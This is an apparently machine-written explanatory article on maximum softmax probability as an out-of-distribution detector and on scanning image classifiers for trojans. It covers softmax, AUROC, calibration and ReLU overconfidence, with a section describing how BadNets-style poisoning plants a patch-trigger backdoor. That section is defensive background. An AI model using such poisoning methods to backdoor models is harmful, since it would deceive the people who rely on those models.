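# Maximum softmax probability as an out-of-distribution signal, and its use in detecting trojaned classifiers

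## Background: softmax probabilities, unfamiliar inputs and hidden backdoors

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a classifier is the probability it assigns to its top class for a given input. A network that labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.93 has an MSP of 0.93 on that photograph. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using a low MSP as a warning that an input does not resemble the training data. A well-known defect of the score is that networks often assign high probabilities to images of things absent from their training data. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used this defect in TRODO, a program that looks for hidden backdoors in a classifier by measuring how far it can raise the MSP on unfamiliar images.

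### Logits and softmax

An image classifier takes in pixels and, after many layers of arithmetic, produces one raw score for each class it knows. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the logits for an image need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For k classes with logits z₁ to zₖ, the probability of class i is

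pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives the softmax probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "cat", and its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is about 0.665.

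Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Scaling the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the MSP to 0.867, although the order of the classes stays the same. Because the exponential function grows so fast, modest differences between logits produce very uneven probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as a reason why an even split is uncommon even for inputs that belong to no class. With k classes, the lowest possible MSP is 1/k, which requires all the logits to be equal, so a ten-class classifier's MSP can never go below 0.1.

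The three-class network also has no output for "none of these". If it is given a picture of a teapot, it still divides all of its probability among cat, dog and horse, so uncertainty can appear only as a fairly even split.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

This design assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

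Experiments usually use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Developers train classifiers on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a new photograph of a frog is ID and a photograph of an apple is OOD.

The distinction between ID and OOD inputs is less clear than that example suggests. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) formally define a distribution as OOD if, roughly, nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. For image classifiers, they use class labels to decide. A blurry photo of a dog is ID for a network with a dog class, while a sharp photo of an apple is OOD if the network has no apple class. A different dataset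 can therefore still contain ID images. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small object photographs, before using it as a source of OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues sort the remaining OOD datasets into near-OOD, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which do not. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes of its own. Like CIFAR-10, both show specific objects. The far group contains handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers, textures and scenery. Mirzaei and colleagues make the same distinction, using a fish as an example of near-OOD and an MNIST digit as an example of far-OOD. Far-OOD images are generally easier to detect. For the larger ImageNet dataset, however, Zhang and colleagues found resemblance too hard to judge because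 its thousand classes are so varied. They instead grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so "near-OOD" on that benchmark partly means "hard to detect".

### From a score to a detector

An MSP detector accepts an image as ID if its MSP is above a chosen threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. With a threshold of 0.7, it would flag the photograph from the worked example, whose MSP was 0.665. The detector works if ID images tend to have higher MSPs than OOD images. The classifier does not have to be calibrated, which would mean that its stated probabilities match the share of its predictions that are right.

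Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector because one group of inputs may be far larger than the other. If 99 of every 100 inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time but detects no OOD inputs. The threshold must also be chosen, and raising it tends to reject more OOD inputs but also more ID inputs. For these reasons, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts, across all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% means perfect separation.

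This is easy to compute by hand on a small sample. Suppose three ID images have MSPs of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD images have MSPs of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40. Comparing every ID image with every OOD image gives nine pairs:

| ID image | against OOD 0.95 | against OOD 0.50 | against OOD 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.90 | lower | higher | higher |
| 0.60 | lower | higher | higher |

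The ID image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%. (A tie would count as half.) The other two pairs both contain the same OOD image, which the classifier misjudged with high confidence.

A second common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), instead fixes the threshold so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better. With only three ID images in the example, the threshold has to accept all three to reach 95%. It must therefore be just below 0.60, which means it also accepts one of the three OOD images, the one scoring 0.95.

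AUROC and the false-positive rate can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the plain MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD images. The AUROC was 95.3%, which looks close to perfect, but the false-positive rate was 34.7%, meaning that about a third of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

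Papers also differ in which inputs they count as "positives". Liang and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use ID inputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. This choice changes the false-positive rate but not the AUROC. If OOD inputs are the positives, catching all three OOD images in the small sample requires a threshold above 0.95, which rejects two of the three ID images. The false-positive rate is then 67%, compared with 33% under the other convention.

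### Adversarial perturbations

So far the images have been as the camera left them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that someone computes in order to move the model's output in a chosen direction. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. Each round applies

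xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

Here J is the quantity to increase, and its gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The method takes a step of size α in that direction. If the result is more than a fixed distance from the original image, the projection Π moves it to the nearest permitted point. The distance may be the largest change to any one pixel value or the straight-line length of the whole change. In most attacks J is the network's training loss, so increasing it causes mistakes, but J can also be the MSP.

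Adversarial training is the usual countermeasure. At each training step, PGD searches for the permitted perturbation that most increases the network's loss, and the weights are then adjusted to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 models tested under the same kind of limit on pixel changes, and the most robust of them reaches 75.28% against a standard suite of four attacks and 93.6% on unperturbed images. Across that group, adversarially trained models are on average about 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than normally trained networks of matching design. All these figures are for in-distribution images.

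### Trojan attacks

In a trojan attack, also called a backdoor attack, the attacker deliberately introduces a weakness into a classifier, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness that arose from ordinary training. The trojaned classifier behaves normally unless an input carries the attacker's trigger, a pattern or transformation that activates the backdoor.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor by copying some of the training images, stamping a small patch on each copy, changing the copies' labels to suit the attack, and adding them to the training set. The network learned the ordinary task, but also learned to give patched images the attacker's labels. The number of altered images can be small. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a test suite for attacks and defences, uses between 0.1% and 10% of the training data, which is 50 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

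In one experiment the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a traffic sign. The trojaned network misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on clean photographs would have seen almost nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

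Researchers judge a backdoor attack by the classifier's clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), defines as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. Some attacks pair a visible patch with a false label. Others leave the labels correct and alter only the images, and some use triggers that differ from image to image. Defences have not been tested broadly enough to reflect this variety. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet.

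Attacks also differ in the class they make the classifier predict for a triggered input. An all-to-one backdoor uses a single target class, so triggered images of a frog, a ship and a horse are all classified as "truck". In an all-to-all backdoor, the target depends on the true class. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits that made the classifier read each digit as the next, such as a 3 as a 4, and it worked on more than 99% of triggered images. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) also lists untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A defence that searches for one suspiciously easy target class works poorly when the attacker has spread the targets over all the classes.

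A defender can look for a trojan in the inputs or in the model. Input filtering checks each image while the classifier is in use and tries to block those that carry a trigger. Trojan scanning takes place before the classifier is used and produces one result for the whole trained model. Filtering has the advantage that any attack image contains the trigger, whereas a scanner usually has to determine whether the model has a backdoor without having seen the trigger.

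Organisations often obtain models from vendors or public repositories and cannot inspect the training data, so they still need to scan the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a US intelligence community research programme that concentrated on finished models for this reason. The programme also found that networks trained without tampering can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit some of these much like planted triggers. A scanner therefore has to distinguish trojaned models from clean ones with natural weaknesses.

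Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and trojan scanning are both concerned with when a network assigns high confidence to an input it should not recognise. An OOD detector that relies on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) fails when a network trained only on animals assigns a teapot a probability of 0.99. Similar misplaced confidence may reveal a trojaned network, such as the 95% confidence produced by adding a yellow square to a stop sign.

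## 2016: the top softmax probability proposed as a detector

In a paper posted on 7 October 2016 and published in revised form in 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect a classifier's mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Every softmax classifier already produced this number, and engineers had been designing machines that refuse uncertain inputs since the 1950s. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a broad set of measurements on images, text and speech. The MSP usually separated correct answers from mistakes, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even where the probabilities were far too high.

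### Chow's rule

The option to refuse an answer came from machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noisy equipment made some characters hard to identify, and *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) showed which characters to reject to make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists this as the first use of rejection in classification. Chow returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and researchers now call the result Chow's rule.

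Under the rule, a machine classifies an input if the most likely class has a probability of at least T, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold T follows from the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 units and handing the character to a human typist costs 1. If the most likely class has probability p, then classifying costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, because 1 − p is the chance of an error. Rejecting always costs 1, so it is the cheaper choice whenever p is below 0.9. In general, as Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, sets out,

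T = 1 − (cost of a rejection) / (cost of an error)

and no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

All of this assumes that p is the true probability. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that the rule is no longer optimal when p is only a classifier's estimate. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, a single threshold accepts some inputs it should reject and rejects some it should accept, and moving it can't fix both errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule on images of farmland. However, they set the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats Chow's rule as the ideal,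 and it too defines the rule using the true class probabilities.

Garris and Wilson (1992) had already thresholded a neural network's top output in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, working at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with hand-printed digits from 2,100 forms. Rejecting the 15% of digits with the lowest top outputs raised accuracy on the rest from 94% to 98%. They expected a second network, trained to predict mistakes from all ten outputs, to do better. It did no better, and slightly worse at high rejection rates, even though they had trained it on errors from the same forms. They attributed this to the classifier pushing its highest output close to 1 and the others close to 0, which left little extra information in the other nine.

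Some of the inputs in that system had no right answer. When the software that separated the characters failed, the network received half of a 4, or a 5 joined to a 6. Chow's theory doesn't cover such inputs because it assumes that every input belongs to a known class. According to Dalitz, Dubuisson and Masson introduced the distinction in 1993 between "ambiguity" rejection, for inputs that could belong to several known classes, and "distance" rejection, for inputs too far from the training data to belong to any.

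*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the second kind novelty rejection and argues that an ordinary neural network can't provide it, because such a network learns how probable each class is for a given input but not how probable the input itself is. Dalitz had taken a similar view of thresholds on class probabilities, writing that any outliers they catch are "a mere random side effect". On this reasoning, the MSP should help find misclassified inputs, but there is no good reason to expect it to find OOD ones.

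### Spotting misclassified inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on both problems and kept them apart. In the misclassification task, every input comes from the classifier's ordinary test set. They divided the test examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated how often a correct one had the higher MSP. These are some of the results from the October 2016 version:

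| Classifier | Share of test examples wrong | AUROC for right against wrong | Mean MSP on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5% | 98% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.8% | 93% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 25.1% | 86% | 63% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.8% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 89% | 53% |
| Parts of speech in newswire | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |

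The AUROCs are all high, but so are the probabilities in the last column. The digit classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to answers that were all wrong.

The AUROC of 98% also overstates how useful the digit detector would be to someone checking its warnings. Errors are so rare that false alarms on even a small share of the correctly classified digits can outnumber them. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are errors and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. For the digits this area was 44%, far above the 1.5% that random flagging would give, but averaged over the curve, more than half of the flagged digits were correctly classified.

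### Spotting unfamiliar images

The OOD task mixed the test set with inputs from other sources and used AUROC to measure how well the top softmax probability separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's accuracy, and most of the unfamiliar inputs have no correct label among its classes.

The unfamiliar images for the two CIFAR classifiers came from SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. In the published version, the AUROC was 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100. A small MNIST classifier reached 85% against notMNIST, a set of characters in printed typefaces. Hendrycks and Gimpel roughly rated an AUROC of 90% or more as excellent, 70% to 80% as fair and 60% to 70% as poor, but called this scale debatable.

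The scene photographs were a fairly easy test, since Zhang and colleagues later classed scenery as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. The results also depend on the network. In October 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel were using a narrower network, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SUN was 80%, 11 points below the published figure, while the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was almost unchanged at 94%. An AUROC for the MSP therefore measures how one trained classifier performs on one pair of datasets, and is weak evidence about the score in general.

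### Text and speech

The text and speech experiments varied more in how unfamiliar the inputs were. In some, Hendrycks and Gimpel left certain subjects out of the training data and used those subjects as OOD inputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 61% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
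| 6 Reuters news subjects | 2 held-out subjects | 92% | 72% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire, parts of speech | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire, parts of speech | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | The same speech with background noise | 98–100% | 52–60% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The newsgroup classifier's results show why the two tasks need separate tests. Its mean MSP was 53% on posts it misclassified and 65% on posts about subjects absent from its training data, so a threshold that catches most of its mistakes would miss many of the unfamiliar posts. The pattern was reversed for the classifier for 40 Reuters subjects, whose mean MSP was 62% on its mistakes and 47% on the held-out subjects.

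The weblog result of 61% is not far above guessing, and the choice of data explains much of it. The classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, so the detector had to tell word by word whether the text came from the *Wall Street Journal* or from a weblog. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and marked them as "atypically close to the training distribution". The weblog words count as OOD because of their source, but most are ordinary words in ordinary positions. A classifier trained on newspapers can label words like "the" or "yesterday" with justified confidence, so a detector that relies on low confidence cannot flag them.

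An experiment on speech showed the same thing more directly. The recogniser in the table turned a recording into a sequence of speech sounds. Hendrycks and Gimpel added noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains, quietly enough that a listener could still make out the speaker, and the recogniser's errors more than doubled. The MSP separated clean from noisy recordings almost perfectly, but only after they left out the logit for the "blank" symbol, which the recogniser predicts with high confidence at most moments whatever the recording contains.

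Hendrycks and Gimpel then tried a different network, which classified short slices of sound and handled noise much better. Noise raised its error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. Against the same kinds of noise at the same volume, the AUROC of the MSP fell to about 80% on average, and to 68% for restaurant noise. The two networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. Still, they concluded that the MSP was of little use here because the noise had barely affected the network's accuracy. That fits the older theory of rejection quite well, since a low MSP is a sign that the network is confused and reveals an unfamiliar input only if that input confuses the network.

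### Ranking inputs and stating a probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel also gave their MNIST classifier images of random Gaussian noise. Its mean MSP on them was 91%, although the images contained no digits and sensible probabilities would have been close to 10% for each class. MSP still separated real digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because the real digits usually scored even higher.

A small invented set of scores, with four digits and five images of noise, has the same two properties:

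| Input | MSP | MSP to the tenth power |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Digit | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Digit | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| Noise | 0.960 | 0.665 |
| Noise | 0.940 | 0.539 |
| Digit | 0.930 | 0.484 |
| Noise | 0.920 | 0.434 |
| Noise | 0.900 | 0.349 |
| Noise | 0.830 | 0.155 |

The noise has a mean MSP of 0.91. Comparing each digit with each noise image gives 20 pairs, and the digit scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 90%. Raising every score to the tenth power lowers the noise mean to 0.43 but doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays at 90%. A threshold of 0.97 on the original scores accepts three digits and rejects all the noise, and a threshold of 0.74 on the new scores does the same. The two columns are therefore equivalent as detectors, although at most one could contain true probabilities, and in this example neither does.

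Earlier work on rejection had already used scores that rank predictions correctly without being accurate probabilities. Dalitz points out that Chow's rule works with any measure that rises and falls with the true probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold at 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Hendrickx and colleagues also note that an accurate ranking is often enough.

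One drawback of having only a ranking is that a user can't work out the threshold from how serious an error would be. In the invented example, a user who chose 0.9 that way would accept nearly all of the noise. The threshold has to come from the scores that the particular classifier gives to known inputs, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote of collecting statistics on correct or familiar examples instead of taking each probability at face value.

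The scores also can't be used to estimate accuracy. Fukunaga and Kessell showed in 1972, in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, that with true probabilities the average of 1 − p over a set of unlabeled inputs estimates the error rate. For the five images of noise, that average is 0.09, which would suggest a 9% error rate, but all five answers are wrong.

In the October 2016 version, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean MSP of 98% on Gaussian noise, yet the AUROC was still 84%. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that softmax probabilities have "a poor direct correspondence to confidence", but their case for using the MSP as a detector did not depend on the probabilities being accurate.

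### A second method that reconstructs the input

They did not present the MSP as the best score available. In the October version they also measured how far the whole set of probabilities was from an even split. This gave similar results to the MSP on most tasks, but it raised the AUROC from 84% to 93% for CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's main alternative used more than the output probabilities. They first trained a classifier together with a decoder, an extra set of layers that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal activations, using only familiar examples. They then froze both and added a third part, the abnormality module, which uses the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. They trained this module on clean and deliberately distorted examples to output a single number for how normal an input was. A decoder trained on digits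 should reconstruct a digit well and a letter badly, even if the classifier assigns a high probability to the letter being a 4.

The module helped most where the MSP had performed poorly. On the network that handled noisy speech well, it raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. The AUROC rose from 68% to 95% for restaurant noise and from 79% to 90% for Chinese speech. The module was trained on artificial white, brown and pink noise, so its training data did not include the recorded noises used in the test. On MNIST, the average rose from 93% to 100%, and the result for notMNIST rose from 87% to 100%.

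Part of the MNIST gain is unsurprising because both the training distortions and the test included Gaussian noise. The typeface characters are better evidence because the module was trained only on blurred, rotated and noisy digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the module on speech and MNIST but not on the CIFAR photographs, which are harder to reconstruct. The module also requires a decoder, another round of training, and a choice of distortions to represent all unfamiliar inputs.

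### Why the score became the standard baseline

A classifier computes the MSP in the single forward pass that produces its prediction, so a detector only has to compare it with a threshold. This requires no retraining and no OOD examples. Liang and colleagues, who built on the MSP in 2017, argued that retraining a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs is impractical because the number of such inputs is unlimited, and because a network that had to handle them in addition to its original task might need to be much larger.

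Hendrycks and Gimpel also released their code and asked other researchers not to treat the paper's figures as targets, since networks would keep changing. They asked researchers instead to compute the MSP on their own classifiers and compare new detectors with it, preferably on text as well as images. Testing both methods on the same trained network removes the kind of difference that had moved the CIFAR-100 result by 11 points between the two versions of the paper.

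## 2015 to 2022: why confident networks mislead the score

Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave images of random noise a mean MSP of 91%. Researchers have traced results like this to several causes. Softmax discards some of the information in the logits, and ordinary training pushes the top probability towards 1. Many networks also become more confident as an input moves further from the training data, and some unfamiliar images produce much the same internal features as familiar ones. An attacker can also compute small changes to an image that raise or lower its MSP.

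### Softmax discards the level of the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3) both give an MSP of 0.987. A high logit usually means that the network has found features typical of that class. The highest logit in (2, −3, −3) is low, which is plausible for an image that belongs to none of the classes, but the MSP is the same as for an image that strongly matches its class.

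Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, give an example with two CIFAR-100 test images. The network gave one an MSP of 1.0 and the other 0.998. It classified the first correctly but ranked the correct class 27th for the second. The two images differed much more in their logits than in their probabilities. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is almost equal to the top logit when one class dominates, was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second. Both images were ID, and the pair was picked as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

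### Training makes the logits larger

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For each training image, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a probability of 1 means a loss of zero. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it lowers the loss if that class is correct:

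| Logits | MSP | Loss if the top class is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Training therefore continues to enlarge the logits of images that the network already classifies correctly, as *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) points out. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that if a model can classify all its training data correctly, its weights must grow towards infinity to bring the loss to zero. Developers stop training long before then, and many add weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

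The loss is calculated only on training images, but the network uses the same weights for every other image. If the weights grow, the logits for an image unlike the training data, such as a teapot, can grow too, and the loss does not discourage this.

Large logits also crowd the top probabilities together near 1, an effect called saturation. If an input's logits for two classes differ by 20, the MSP is about 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point. An input with a difference of 30 also gets an MSP of 1, so the MSP can no longer rank the two inputs.

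Correct and incorrect predictions can be hard to separate by score even when their scores are not exactly equal. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes a network that tags biomarkers in medical notes. In a sentence about breast cancer, it correctly tagged "ER" (estrogen receptor) as a biomarker with a probability of 1.0. In a sentence about a patient admitted to the ER (emergency room), it wrongly applied the same tag with a probability of 0.999. A threshold separating the two would have to lie within about 0.001 of 1.

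Exact saturation seems to be a minor problem on common image benchmarks. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu measured its effect in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) using entropy, a score closely related to the MSP that reflects how evenly the probabilities are spread. They divided the logits by ten before applying softmax, which removes the ties. The average AUROC did not change for networks trained from scratch and rose by only 0.3 percentage points for pre-trained ones.

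### Calibration on familiar data

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were often poorly calibrated, even on familiar data. They measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

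Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of those (85%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 65%, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

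Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network design from 1998, with ResNets, which are newer and much deeper. They also tested temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides every logit by a single number T before softmax. They chose T to minimise the cross-entropy loss on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the MSP without changing the predicted class.

| Network | Dataset | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
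|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |

In further experiments, calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, in networks trained with less weight decay, and in networks with batch normalisation. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features cause miscalibration, but they offered an explanation. A large network can fit almost all of its training images, after which it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one CIFAR-100 run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, because the network's probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved.

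Later studies partly revised these findings. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for newer or more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches rather than relying on the convolutional filters used in ResNets, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation models were consistently underconfident on ID data.

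The older designs still behave much as they did in 2017. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives an ECE of 3.5% to 4.6% for four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and 1.1% to 1.8% after temperature scaling. Some of these figures may be too low. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the ECE tends to understate the true calibration error because it groups predictions.

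### Why calibration does not carry over to unfamiliar inputs

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test data all came from the same distribution. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated in their sense and still give every teapot an MSP of 0.99, because calibration is measured only on data from that distribution, which contains no teapots.

A standard classifier can't be calibrated on such inputs. If its classes are cat, dog and horse, any label it gives a teapot is wrong, so its accuracy on teapots is zero and a calibrated confidence would also be zero. But the MSP of a three-class network is always at least one third.

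Temperature scaling lowers the MSP on both OOD and ID inputs. Suppose an image of a teapot produces the logits (10, 2, 0), which give an MSP of 0.9996. With T = 2 they become (5, 1, 0), and the MSP is still 0.976. In a classifier with only two classes, temperature scaling can't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. With more classes the order can change, and Liang and colleagues used this in 2017 to build a corrected detector.

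Temperature scaling can fail even when the inputs still have a correct label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on satellite images with added cloud, using a temperature chosen on clear images. Under heavy cloud, the average ECE of networks pre-trained on satellite data was 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after it. For general-purpose networks, it rose from 24.1% to 25.1%. Averaging the outputs of several networks helped only partially and multiplied the computation required. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that corrections made after training became less useful as the test data moved away from the training data, and eventually made calibration worse.

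### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks becomes almost fully confident on inputs far enough from the training data. The proof covers networks whose units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. It also allows convolutional layers, the skip connections in ResNets, average and max pooling, and "leaky" ReLUs, which only shrink negative inputs.

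The theorem states that, for almost every input x, the MSP on αx approaches 1 as the number α increases. For an image, αx is the image with every pixel value multiplied by α.

The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. If every unit stays in the same state, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs therefore divide into regions, with one such formula for each logit in each region. There are finitely many regions because there are finitely many combinations of on and off.

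Each region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. It cannot leave a region and later return, because convexity would place the stretch in between inside the region too. Since there are finitely many regions, αx must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, each logit is a fixed slope times α, plus a constant. Suppose the three logits are 2α + 1, α + 3 and −α:

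| α | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, −1 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 5, 5, −2 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 11, 8, −5 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 21, 13, −10 | 0.9997 |

The logit with the steepest slope eventually becomes the largest, and its lead over the others grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

The argument fails if two classes share the steepest slope, because neither then grows faster than the other. Hein and colleagues therefore assumed that no two classes have identical linear coefficients within a region. They considered this a very weak condition and found it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. Two slopes can still tie for some inputs x, but these make up a negligible share of all inputs, which is why the theorem says "almost every".

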